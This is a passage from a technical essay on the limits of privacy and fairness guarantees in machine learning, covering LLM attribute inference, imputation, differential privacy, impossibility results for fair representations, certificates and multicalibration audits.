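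The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, ages, dates, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Its overall accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the attributes that human readers had found easiest, but by only 8 on the hardest. The tool was much better at hiding facts that people had stated outright than facts that GPT-4 had to infer.

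Later tests have given similar results. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, on 208 real Reddit users after filtering out comments that directly disclosed their age or sex. The method from the 2023 study got these two attributes right about 92% of the time, counting an age range as correct if it contained the true age. On artificial users with eight attributes, three methods scored between 87% and 89%. Language models wrote those users' comments from invented profiles (*SPARC*, 2026), which avoids publishing real people's data but may make the clues tidier than in real life.

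Khan and colleagues' own method was slightly less accurate, at about 85% on the real users, but it traces each guess to particular posts. It typically cited only about 3% of a person's comments. Given only those comments, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random comments. Rewriting a few posts may therefore protect a user considerably, but the gap between 52% and 85% suggests that many other clues are scattered across the rest of the person's history.

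The ads people are shown can also reveal private facts about them, even if they write nothing. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, stopped letting advertisers target users by sensitive categories such as political beliefs, health causes and sexual orientation. This resembles deleting the sensitive column, but the system that decides who sees each ad still learns from users' behaviour. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Chen, Tag and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash more than 435,000 ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. From the ads alone, it predicted attributes such as education, employment and party preference better than guesses based on census data, and about as well as people, at 1/223 of the cost. A browser extension that can read web pages, such as a coupon finder, could collect the same ads.

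More capable models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The newer models may detect subtler clues, but their accuracy still depends on how much information the posts or ads contain.

### Why a publisher can't approve one column at a time

Suppose the hospital checks each column before publication and removes any that could raise a patient's probability of having the condition above 10%. All twenty clues from the earlier example pass, because each one alone raises the probability only to 6.4%. But an adversary who combines them still arrives at a probability of 91%.

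Even a column that reveals nothing by itself can fully reveal a sensitive fact when combined with other data. In Dwork and Naor's attack, the simulator could learn nothing about Alice's test results from the hint, but an adversary who also had the hospital's statistics could recover them completely. A reviewer who looked only at the hint would have approved it because the leak appears only when the two are combined.

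The probability also depends on the population. If only one patient in 1,000 has the condition, the same twenty clues raise the probability to 16%, but if 30% have it, the clues raise it to 99%. The strength of a clue can also vary between populations. Mentioning a hook turn is good evidence that a Reddit user lives in Melbourne, but it adds nothing on a forum for Melbourne drivers. A hospital can't certify a column as harmless without saying which other columns the adversary has and which population the patients come from.

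The hospital could do better by training a model to predict the deleted column from all the remaining columns together. If the model succeeds, an adversary could too. If it fails, an adversary may still succeed with a better method or more facts about Alice. The hospital could remove more columns, but the symptoms and prescriptions that reveal a condition are often what medical researchers want to study.

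### A leaked record or a pattern in the population

To infer Alice's condition, an adversary needs clues about her and a pattern that connects those clues to the condition. A release can supply either one. A table with the diagnosis column deleted supplies clues, and a study of other patients supplies the pattern.

Kosinski and colleagues trained their model on nine tenths of the volunteers at a time and tested it on the rest. The model could therefore predict a man's sexual orientation from his Likes, using a pattern it had learned from other people. His own answer could not have leaked, because the model had never seen it.

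A correct guess is harder to explain when the adversary attacks a model trained on the person's own record, because the guess might come from that record or from a pattern the model learned from everyone. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, separate the two by comparing such attacks with imputation, which statisticians have long used to fill gaps in surveys. Imputation predicts a missing value from a person's other values, using a pattern learned from other records. An adversary can do this without access to the model under attack.

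In one experiment, they trained a neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had. The adversary knew every field except ethnicity in the records of 10,000 of these patients, and had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. Random picks would be right 28% of the time. The adversary also had some complete records of other patients. The table shows how many of the 100 picks were correct on average.

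| Other patients' records | Imputation only | With answers from the network | With the network's inner workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An adversary with 5,000 records already knew the pattern and gained almost nothing from the network. When the adversary had only 50, access to the network's inner workings roughly doubled the success rate. Earlier studies had reported successful attacks on models without comparing them with imputation. Jayaraman and Evans made that comparison and found that the attacks did no better.

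Jayaraman and Evans removed from the training data the roughly 39 Hispanic patients whom the attack had exposed most clearly, then retrained the network. The attack still exposed about 23 of them, so the network did not seem to be leaking individual records.

Differential privacy didn't help either. Jayaraman and Evans retrained the network with a slightly relaxed version at ε = 1, which lowered its accuracy at predicting procedures from 46% to 30%. An attack using only the retrained network's inner workings was right for 49% of the patients it picked from the training data and 48% of those it picked from outside, so having a record in the data made a difference of only one percentage point. But with 50 records, the same attack was still 22 points more accurate than imputation. Differential privacy limits the one-point difference, but not the attack's advantage over imputation.

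### Inferences from noisy counts

In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang found the same problem in published tables. They took three sets of 500,000 US census records and treated education, occupation and salary as the sensitive attributes. As in the earlier example of the women with HIV, the adversary divides one noisy count by another. The result estimates how common an occupation is among people who share two known facts with Alice, such as her sex and marital status.

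Larger groups give more accurate estimates. Han and Wang counted a disclosure when a value was at least three times as common in the group as in the whole dataset and the noisy estimate had at least a 70% chance of falling within 20% of the true share.

At ε = 0.5, there were many disclosures in the education and occupation data, including some values more than 20 times as common in the group. There were none in the salary data, which had more tables to publish and so needed more noise. At ε = 0.01, the disclosures disappeared from all three datasets, but the average error in the counts was about 400% for education and occupation and 2,200% for salary, which made the tables useless. Reducing the error to 10% required raising ε to 0.5 for education and occupation and to 2 for salary, and disclosures then appeared in all three.

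Their definition of a disclosure is broad. An occupation held by 1% of the population and 3% of Alice's group would count, although the adversary would still be 97% sure that she did something else. The number of disclosures is therefore a poor measure of how many people could be harmed. But the conflict between privacy and utility doesn't depend on the definition, because researchers and adversaries both want accurate counts.

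### Whether a population pattern can violate privacy

In an early paper on differential privacy, quoted by Han and Wang, Blum and colleagues (2005) wrote that anything that can be learned about a row from other sources "is not information that the row could hope to keep private". Frank McSherry, one of the co-authors, has similarly argued that statistical inference is just science. On this view, an inference about Alice from other people's records is no more a privacy violation than the smoker's higher premium.

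Han and Wang reply that accurately inferring Alice's HIV status from the published counts breaches her privacy if she wanted that status kept secret, even if her record was never in the data. The computer scientist Graham Cormode also sees a privacy risk when a pattern learned from a model makes guesses about people more accurate, whether or not those people were in the training data.

Jayaraman and Evans take a position between these two views. If the pattern is already public, releasing the model adds no risk, because an adversary could use imputation instead. If it isn't public, the release can give adversaries a new ability, which Jayaraman and Evans consider a legitimate reason for alarm. This seems a better guide for a publisher than either of the other views, but applying it depends on what data the adversary already has. Releasing the Texas network would have made little difference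 to an adversary with 5,000 records but a large difference to one with 50.

Jayaraman and Evans point out that the source of an inference doesn't matter to the person it harms, but it affects how the inference can be prevented. Leaving Alice's record out of the data does not protect her from inferences based on a pattern, so the hospital would have to limit who can use the model or what the model reveals. Legitimate researchers might then lose access to the same pattern.

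## Reusable fair data: why no representation is fair for every later task

A publisher can change the data before releasing them, instead of limiting who can use them. In 2013 Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed transforming a dataset once, so that no later user could treat a group unfairly with it. The transformed version is called a representation, and later users see only this version. A bank could release its customers' records in this form, and lenders, insurers and employers could train their own models on them without considering fairness.

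*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) quotes the original promise that a fair representation would "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier", and proves that no useful representation can do this for every later task. As with privacy, the difficulty is that the publisher has to fix the representation before knowing the users, their tasks or the people they will make decisions about.

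### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Let h be a lender's decision rule, with h = 1 for accepting an applicant and h = 0 for rejecting one, and let A and D be two groups of applicants. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates, so it limits the gap

|Pr[h = 1 | A] − Pr[h = 1 | D]|.

Equalized odds compares the lender's mistakes instead. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who would repay whom the lender rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would not repay whom the lender accepts. Equalized odds requires each rate to be the same in both groups. Lechner and colleagues measure the unfairness as

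½ |FNR_A − FNR_D| + ½ |FPR_A − FPR_D|,

which ranges from 0 to 1. Both definitions compare whole groups, so a rule can satisfy them and still treat a subgroup badly, such as the older women in one group.

The definitions can conflict. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 60% of A and 40% of D would repay. A lender who accepts exactly the applicants who would repay makes no mistakes and so satisfies equalized odds, but the acceptance rates differ by 20 points. If the lender instead accepts the same share of each group, at least 10% of the decisions are wrong, whatever that share is.

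A representation can also hide everyone's group completely and still allow extreme violations of equalized odds. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, call it a common misunderstanding that hiding the group is enough to satisfy every definition of fairness. Suppose half of each group would repay, and the representation gives each person a single bit. The bit is 1 for people in A who would repay and people in D who would not, and 0 for everyone else. Half of each group has a 1, so the bit reveals nothing about anyone's group, and every rule based on it satisfies demographic parity. But a lender who accepts the people with a 1 accepts everyone in A who would repay and nobody in D who would, so the unfairness under equalized odds is 1, the maximum.

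### When the applicants change

Whether a rule satisfies demographic parity depends on who applies, though not on who would repay. Lechner and colleagues prove that every rule that accepts some people and rejects others violates demographic parity on some population.

The first step of the proof is to find a member of A and a member of D who get opposite decisions. If the rule accepts some people in A and rejects others, anyone in D gets the opposite decision from someone in A. If everyone in A gets the same decision, someone in D must get the other one, because the rule doesn't treat everyone alike. Now take a population in which half the people are exactly like this member of A and half are exactly like this member of D. The rule accepts all of one group and none of the other, so the gap in acceptance rates is 100 percentage points.

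If a representation gives at least two people different records, some decision rule based on those records violates demographic parity on some population. The only representation that guarantees demographic parity on every population therefore gives everyone the same record, which makes it useless.

This population is as contrived as the one in which Bob's value determines the number of cancer patients, but a less extreme change can also create a large gap. Suppose a representation sorts university applicants into an "accept" cell and a "reject" cell, and half of each group falls in the accept cell when the publisher designs it. Every rule based only on the cells then has a gap of zero. Another course later uses the same representation, but 80% of its applicants from A and only 20% of those from D fall in the accept cell. If the course admits everyone in that cell, the gap is 60 points, although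 the representation and the rule have not changed.

Lechner and colleagues point out that applicants differ between universities, courses and years. They also describe a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, proportions that differ from those in the publisher's data. But a change in the groups' sizes alone can't break demographic parity, because parity compares rates within each group. The mix of people inside at least one group must also change.

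A limit on this change restores a guarantee. Suppose the share of group A that falls in any combination of cells can change by at most s_A, and the share of group D by at most s_D. No rule's acceptance rates can then change by more than these amounts, so

new gap ≤ old gap + s_A + s_D.

In the university example, each group moved by 30 points, which accounts for the full 60-point gap. If neither group could move by more than 5 points, the gap could not exceed 10. But the publisher would need good reason to believe in such a limit, and it may know nothing about the courses that will use its data.

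Many papers nevertheless report fair representations. Lechner and colleagues explain that in most or all of these papers, the designer has access to the population on which fairness is later measured. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that prepares data for its own branches, but not for a publisher whose data anyone can reuse.

### Two tasks for the same people

A designer can achieve demographic parity if they know the population and it stays fixed. Equalized odds remains a problem because it also depends on the task. Theorem 1 of Lechner and colleagues considers two tasks that have different correct answers for the same people, with success rates that differ between groups in at least one task. It shows that no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for every rule a user might apply to either.

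A representation can't be fair for every later task, because a user can apply the perfect rule for one task to another. Suppose a representation makes it possible to predict perfectly who would repay a loan and who would stay in a job for a year. Each group has 100 people.

| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay and stay | 40 | 30 |
| Would repay but not stay | 20 | 10 |
| Would stay but not repay | 10 | 20 |
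| Would do neither | 30 | 40 |

An employer uses the loan rule and hires everyone who would repay. Of the 50 people in each group who would stay, the employer rejects 10 in A (20%) and 20 in D (40%). Of the 50 in each group who would leave, the employer hires 20 in A (40%) and 10 in D (20%). The unfairness under equalized odds is 0.2.

The lemma behind the theorem shows that changing the numbers doesn't help unless the groups have equal success rates. The employer's error rates are equal across groups only if both groups have the same ratio of "stay but not repay" to "repay and stay" and the same ratio of "repay but not stay" to "neither". Now suppose a lender makes the reverse mistake and accepts everyone who would stay in a job. The lender's error rates are equal only if both groups also have the same ratio of "repay but not stay" to "repay and stay" and the same ratio of "stay but not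 repay" to "neither". Together these ratios connect all four rows, so each row must make up the same share of both groups. The two groups would then have the same repayment rate and the same rate of staying in a job.

The paper overlooks an exception to the theorem. If the two tasks have exactly opposite answers, the rule for one task is wrong about everyone in the other. Its error rates are then 100% in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. Lechner and colleagues also state a broader result for a fixed population, but their proof changes the population, so Theorem 1 is better evidence for the fixed-population case.

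Predictive rate parity, another definition of fairness, can fail with a single task. It requires the people a lender accepts to be equally likely to repay in both groups, and likewise for those it rejects. No representation can stop a lender from accepting everyone, which violates parity if 60% of A and 40% of D would repay.

### Malicious, accuracy-driven and fairness-driven users

Theorem 1 is less worrying if users are honest and careful. With a representation that allows perfect accuracy, an employer can predict exactly who will stay, which satisfies equalized odds. The harm comes from employers who use the wrong rule, either deliberately or because they trained their model on the wrong outcome.

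Lechner and colleagues therefore distinguish between three users. A malicious user wants to discriminate, so every rule the representation allows has to be fair. An accuracy-driven user ignores fairness and chooses the most accurate rule, so only the most accurate rules have to be fair. A fairness-driven user looks for a rule that is both fair and reasonably accurate, so the representation only has to allow one such rule.

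A publisher can delete a column from a dataset, much as "ban the box" policies stopped employers from using applicants' criminal history. The effect on fairness depends on the user's aim. Deleting a column never gives a malicious user new ways to discriminate or a fairness-driven user new ways to be fair, but it can make an accuracy-driven user's decisions either fairer or less fair.

Lechner and colleagues prove this with a construction that works for 100 loan applicants, of whom 50 would repay and 30 members of A and 20 members of D would not. The column separates 20 people who would repay from 10 members of A who would not. One lender has detailed data that correctly sort everyone else. Another has sparser data that also can't separate the other 30 people who would repay from the 20 members of D who would not.

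If a lender can't tell two kinds of people apart, the most accurate rule is to treat them all like the majority. Here the majority would always repay, so the lender accepts everyone in the mixed group.

| Lender's data | Wrongly accepted in A, out of 30 | Wrongly accepted in D, out of 20 | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with the column | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed, column deleted | 10 | 0 | 1/6 |
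| Sparse, with the column | 0 | 20 | 1/2 |
| Sparse, column deleted | 10 | 20 | 1/3 |

Deleting the column makes the lender with sparse data fairer only because it now makes more mistakes about A as well, and nobody in D gets a better decision.

Two columns that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. In another example, each of two columns contains a 1 for half of each group, so neither column alone reveals anyone's group. But the two values are always equal for members of A and different for members of D, so a malicious user with both columns can accept all of A and none of D. As with Dwork and Naor's hint, a publisher can't judge one column without considering the others.

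### Training against a simulated adversary

Deleting the column that records people's group doesn't hide the group, because other columns act as proxies for it. Many researchers have therefore trained neural networks to remove information about the group from the whole record. Edwards and Storkey proposed such a method in 2015, and Madras and colleagues developed it further in 2018. Generative adversarial privacy applies the same idea to private attributes.

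The method trains two networks against each other. An encoder produces the representation, and a simulated adversary tries to predict each person's group from it. The adversary adjusts itself to reduce its own error. The encoder adjusts itself to reduce

task error − λ × adversary's error,

where a larger λ puts more weight on hiding the group. If training goes well, the representation remains useful and the adversary does no better than chance.

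But this result shows only that one adversary failed. After the representation is published, a real adversary can train a new network on it, and the representation can no longer adapt to evade that network. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) cites four studies, including Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in which adversarial training made representations look much fairer than they were.

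Shen and colleagues tested several methods on US census data, using a seven-layer network as the adversary, which was much stronger than those in earlier papers. The table shows how well new networks could predict people's gender and whether they earned at least $50,000. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Representation | Gender | Income |
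|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide gender | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 80.0% |
| Method from Zemel and colleagues | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Method from Shen and colleagues | 57.3% | 68.1% |

Adversarial training hid almost nothing from the new adversary. The comparison may be unfair to the older methods, because Shen and colleagues adapted them to a setting where the publisher doesn't know the later task. Their own method penalises a statistical measure of the distance between the two groups' representations instead of training an adversary.

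The protection their method gives also depends on which model an adversary uses. When they applied it to photographs of faces, logistic regression, a simple model, recovered gender with a balanced accuracy of only 52.6%. A support vector machine, which can find more complicated patterns, reached 75.7%. A publisher who tested only the simple model would have wrongly concluded that the representation revealed almost nothing about gender.

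The choice of what to test matters too. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, studied a language model that summarises hospital stays. Such a system may store vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from each patient's notes. They trained the model to make patients' recorded race hard to recover from one of these vectors, the model's internal state at the last word or symbol of its input. They then trained new classifiers to identify recorded race from five equally common categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

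After the training, classifiers using that vector were right about 20% of the time, down from about 23%. Classifiers using another vector, the average of the model's internal states over the whole input, were still right 27% to 33% of the time, so the training had left a larger leak than the one it removed. When Liu and colleagues targeted the average directly, the best result was still about 31%. Training for longer also brought back some of the signal in the first vector, raising the classifiers' accuracy to almost 23%.

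Another classifier correctly predicted race about 30% of the time from the summaries themselves, and did the same with summaries written by hospital staff. Some of the signal is therefore in the medical content, and a publisher might have to remove useful information to hide race.

In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six earlier methods on three datasets. They set a limit on the demographic parity gap and trained each method 20 times on different samples. Five of the methods, including the one from Madras and colleagues, exceeded the limit more often when a new classifier was trained to predict the group than when it was trained for an ordinary task.

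*10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. If a network uses no randomness and never gives two different inputs the same output, it loses no information. An adversary can then in principle recover everything the original data revealed about a person's group, even if training has made that information hard to find. Many common network designs have this problem. To remove the information, a network has to add randomness or round so coarsely that different people get the same output.

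Random noise protects a sensitive attribute only if the adversary can't average it away. *FairNVT* (2026) describes an image model that adds noise to the part of its representation that carries the sensitive attribute. Averaging several noisy copies made the attribute easier to recover, just as an analyst can average away Laplace noise by repeating the same query.

### Certificates for a known population

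Coarse rounding has the further advantage that the publisher can calculate how unfair any later rule could be. The calculation uses a simple link between decisions and guesses about people's group. Suppose a lender accepts 55% of A and 45% of D. An adversary who guesses that every accepted person belongs to A and every rejected person to D is right about 55% of each group. In general, a rule's gap equals 2 × BA − 1, where BA is the balanced accuracy of this guess. If BA* is the balanced accuracy of the best possible adversary, then for every rule

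gap ≤ 2 × BA* − 1.

The best adversary is hard to find. The network that recovered gender with 57.3% balanced accuracy corresponds to a gap of 14.6 points, but a more accurate adversary would correspond to a larger gap.

Jovanović and colleagues avoid this search with a method called FARE. It uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same record. In one of their trees, for example, a cell contains everyone older than 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. Suppose a tree has three cells:

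| Cell | Share of A | Share of D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |

The rule that favours A most accepts only the cells where A has the larger share. Here it accepts only cell 1, which gives a gap of 10 points. No learning algorithm can produce a larger gap, because the representation does not distinguish people in the same cell.

The publisher knows these shares only from a sample, so FARE allows for sampling error in each cell and produces a certificate, which is an upper limit on the gap that holds with 95% confidence. In one test on health records, where the groups were people under and over 60, the limit was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 classifiers on the representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and the gap for every classifier was below the limit.

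A limit of 39 points still allows a lot of discrimination. Stricter certificates are possible, but they reduce accuracy, as these results for predicting Californians' incomes show. Always predicting the more common answer would be right about 64% of the time.

| Priority | Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap, in points | Certificate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
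| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 | 30.3 |

More cells preserve more information, but each cell then contains fewer people, which makes its shares more uncertain and the certificate weaker.

FARE makes no assumption about what the population looks like, but it assumes that later applicants come from the same population as the sample. In the earlier university example, FARE could have certified a gap close to zero, and the later course would still have had a gap of 60 points. Real changes may be much smaller. When Jovanović and colleagues designed representations with Californian data from 2015 and tested them on data from 2016, the results got only somewhat worse. But one year in one state is weak evidence about how a representation would perform at a different bank or in a different country.

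Luo and colleagues' method lets the publisher choose both the limit and the confidence level. It designs a representation with most of the data, trains a separate adversary on it, and uses the remaining data to test whether the gap is below the limit. If the representation fails the test, the method returns no solution. With a confidence level of 90%, it stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs and usually found a solution. It also tended to allow more accurate predictions than FARE, whose certificates were often several times larger than the chosen limit.

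To get this guarantee, Luo and colleagues also have to assume that the adversary they train is close to the best possible one. This is more plausible than in earlier adversarial methods, because the adversary trains on the finished representation, but the face experiment shows how much the choice of adversary can matter. The guarantee still holds when the task changes, because demographic parity doesn't depend on the right answers. Luo and colleagues leave changes in the applicants or the groups to future work.

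### Approximate fairness for unknown tasks

FARE can also certify equalized odds, but only for a task whose right answers the publisher already has. Guarantees for unknown tasks require restricting what those tasks can be. In *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*, Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2019) learn one representation from several similar tasks and use the similarities to prove limits on how much accuracy and demographic parity can worsen on new tasks.

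Shen and colleagues restrict the tasks differently, to those that the representation predicts well. They use two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, α, is the largest demographic parity gap that any rule can produce. The second, β, measures how badly the representation predicts the task, so that the best balanced accuracy is 1 − β/2. They prove that seven measures of unfairness, including the one for equalized odds, are all at most

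C × max(α, β),

where C depends on the measure, the groups' sizes and their success rates.

This works because a representation that predicts repayment well gives different records to people who would repay and people who would not. If the two groups also look alike overall, then the people who would repay must look roughly alike in both groups, so a lender can't treat them very differently based on their group. The single bit that hid everyone's group but allowed extreme unfairness is consistent with this. By itself it carries no information about who would repay, so β is 1 and the guarantee doesn't limit unfairness.

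The result is compatible with the impossibility theorems. Shen and colleagues assume that the population doesn't change, and describe their work as complementing that of Lechner and colleagues. With a fixed population, α and β can both be zero only if the two groups have the same success rate, the case Theorem 1 leaves open. If the success rates differ, hiding the group makes the predictions less accurate, and the guarantee can only be approximate.

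The approximation is much more useful on some data than on others. Shen and colleagues tested it on artificial images, with an object's colour as the "group" and the background colour as the task. The two were independent, and the guarantee limited the unfairness under equalized odds to 0.092. In the census data, 31.6% of one gender and 12.1% of the other had high incomes, and the limit was 0.763, which rules out very little. The classifier they trained did much better, with an unfairness of 0.024, but another user's classifier might not. Both limits rely on estimates of α from a trained adversary, so a stronger adversary could raise them.

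The guarantee doesn't cover tasks that the representation predicts poorly. Shen and colleagues consider this a small loss, because nobody is likely to use an inaccurate model. That is reasonable to expect of a lender who wants accuracy and checks the model before using it, but not of a malicious lender, who may not care whether the predictions are accurate.

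## Fairness for every subgroup: limiting which groups an auditor may choose

If a publisher can't guarantee that later lenders will be fair, an auditor can check each lender's decisions instead. Demographic parity and equalized odds don't protect subgroups, so the auditor could require equal error rates in every possible group. But then any lender who makes mistakes would fail.

Suppose 500 of a lender's 1,000 applicants would not repay, and the lender accepts 60 of those 500. Its false positive rate is 12%. But an auditor who learns the outcomes can define a group of only those 60 people, and the false positive rate in that group is 100%. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) points out that anyone could accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness in this way.

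The accusation works even against the best possible predictions. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a forecaster who gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, matching the forecasts. The first city's mayor could still complain that the forecasts overstated the chance of rain on her two dry days, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry. Protecting every group would require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a limited sample.

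Both papers solve this problem by fixing a family of groups in advance. Each group needs a description that someone can check against people's records, such as "women over 60 who rent their homes". The auditor can pick any group in the family, even after seeing the decisions, but can't form a group of 60 people just because the lender misjudged them.

### Fairness gerrymandering

The family of groups has to include combinations of attributes. In an example from Kearns and colleagues, a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier accepts exactly the Black men and the white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it satisfies demographic parity for both, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and note that it can happen by accident.

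Their definition limits the unfairness to every group g in the family:

(share of the population in g) × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ.

In the example, Black women make up 25% of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so the product is 0.125. For women as a whole, the product is zero. A similar definition for false positives compares false positive rates instead of acceptance rates, and replaces the group's share of the population with the share who are in the group and should get a negative decision.

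To train a classifier that meets this standard, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms. The Auditor looks for the group with the largest violation. The Learner then trains a new classifier, with a penalty for unfairness to the groups the Auditor has found so far. After many rounds, the result is a random mixture of all the Learner's classifiers. If both algorithms solve their tasks perfectly, the mixture is almost as accurate as the best one that meets the standard, and no group in the family has a violation that exceeds γ by more than a small amount.

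Kearns and colleagues tested a simpler version on data about 1,994 US communities, predicting which ones had high rates of violent crime. The family contained every group definable by a weighted sum of 18 attributes, mostly related to race. With only a loose fairness constraint, the classifier misclassified 12% of communities and had an unfairness of 0.025. Reducing the unfairness to zero raised the error rate to 21%, compared with 30% for always predicting low crime. These figures come from the training data, so they show the trade-off but not how well it carries over to new data.

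### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues study predictors that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk fall ill. A hospital could achieve calibration by giving every patient the average risk, but this would hide which patients are in most danger. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in the family.

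Let S be a group, v a score, and S_v the members of S with that score. The predictor is α-multicalibrated if, for every S in the family and every v, the average true probability in S_v is within α of v. The definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because some S_v may contain too few people to check.

The algorithm repeatedly audits the scores and corrects them:

1. Give everyone a score of 50%, or start with the scores from an existing model.
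2. Pick a group and a score, and find the members of the group with that score.
3. If there are enough of them, compare their average score with the share who fell ill in a sample.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift the scores of all these people by the difference.
5. Repeat until no group and score fail the test.

Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of older city, older rural, younger city and younger rural patients. The true risk is 80% for older city patients and 40% for everyone else. The family of groups contains older patients, younger patients and city patients.

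| Patients audited | Current score | Actual rate | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| City, score 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| City, score 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Older, score 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Younger, score 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The fourth row undoes an earlier correction. The older patients with a score of 60% had an average risk of 60% until the scores of the city patients among them rose to 80%, which left only the rural patients with a score of 60%.

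The loop can't go on forever, because every correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. If a correction shifts the scores of a share b of the population by exactly their average error, d, the average squared distance from the true probabilities falls by b × d². If everyone starts with a score of 50%, this average is at most 0.25. If each correction affects at least 1% of the population and shifts their scores by at least 5 points, it reduces the average by at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

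Correcting an existing model therefore barely reduces its accuracy, whereas the classifiers of Kearns and colleagues became less accurate as they became fairer. But multicalibration doesn't equalize error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Equal error rates could require a genetics company to understate their risk. Multicalibration also takes the outcomes in the data as given. If past discrimination lowered a group's incomes, accurate scores will reflect that, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that preferential treatment may then be justified.

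Multicalibration can miss gerrymandering too. Suppose the four combinations of age and location are equally common, and the true risk is 60% for older rural and younger city patients and 40% for the rest. The average risk is then 50% for older, younger, city and rural patients, so a score of 50% for everyone passes every test unless the family of groups includes combinations such as older city patients.

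### How much data an audit needs

An auditor sees only a sample, in which some groups will look worse than they are by chance. Suppose the auditor wants to know what share of the population is both in a given group and misjudged by the lender. For a random sample of n people, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the sample share differs from the true share by t or more:

probability ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

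With a family C of |C| groups, the probability that at least one estimate is this far off is at most |C| times as large. Setting 2|C|e^(−2nt²) equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n)).

For 1,000 groups, 10,000 people and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.023, so the auditor can be 95% confident that all 1,000 estimates are within 2.3 percentage points of the truth. For a million groups, the margin rises only to 3.0 points, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of groups.

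Small groups remain difficult, because 2.3% of the population is more people than a group making up 1% of it contains. The auditor can do better by applying the formula to each group separately, with n as the number of that group's members in the sample.

| Members in the sample | Margin for the group's own error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 23 points |

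If the lender misjudges 30 of the 100 members in the sample, the group's true error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 53%.

Both definitions therefore tolerate more unfairness towards small groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues leave out groups below a minimum size, and Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap by the group's share of the population. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) objects that this multiplication can excuse extreme discrimination. In its example, a classifier accepts 80% of the majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is a share p of the population, the weighted gap is 0.7 × p × (1 − p). This is 0.175 when the minority is half of the population but 0.007 when it is 1%, although the classifier accepts 10% of the minority in both cases.

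Giving small groups full weight may lead a lender to correct gaps that exist only in the sample. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) criticises many training methods for reacting to every observed gap, even those that could be noise. Its alternative, SAFT, tests whether each gap is statistically significant and adjusts for the number of groups tested. But a test can also miss real discrimination. With the margins above, an auditor with data on only 100 members of a group could easily miss a true gap of 20 points.

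Multicalibration needs more data than ordinary calibration because it checks every score within every group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reducing the error to α takes data on about 1/α³ people, compared with 1/α². Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.05 takes 8,000 people instead of 400. The guarantee for the original 2017 algorithm required about 1/α⁷, or 1.28 billion. The 1/α³ requirement applies when the number of groups grows as α shrinks, but 1/α² is still enough for a fixed number of groups.

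The formula for t assumes that the auditor lists the groups before looking at the sample, but in the correction loop, which patients are checked next depends on earlier corrections. If the loop keeps using the same sample, it may start correcting chance patterns in that sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with differential privacy. Because no single record can then affect the scores much, the corrections also work for patients outside the sample. This takes less data than drawing a new sample for every correction.

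### Why finding the worst group is hard

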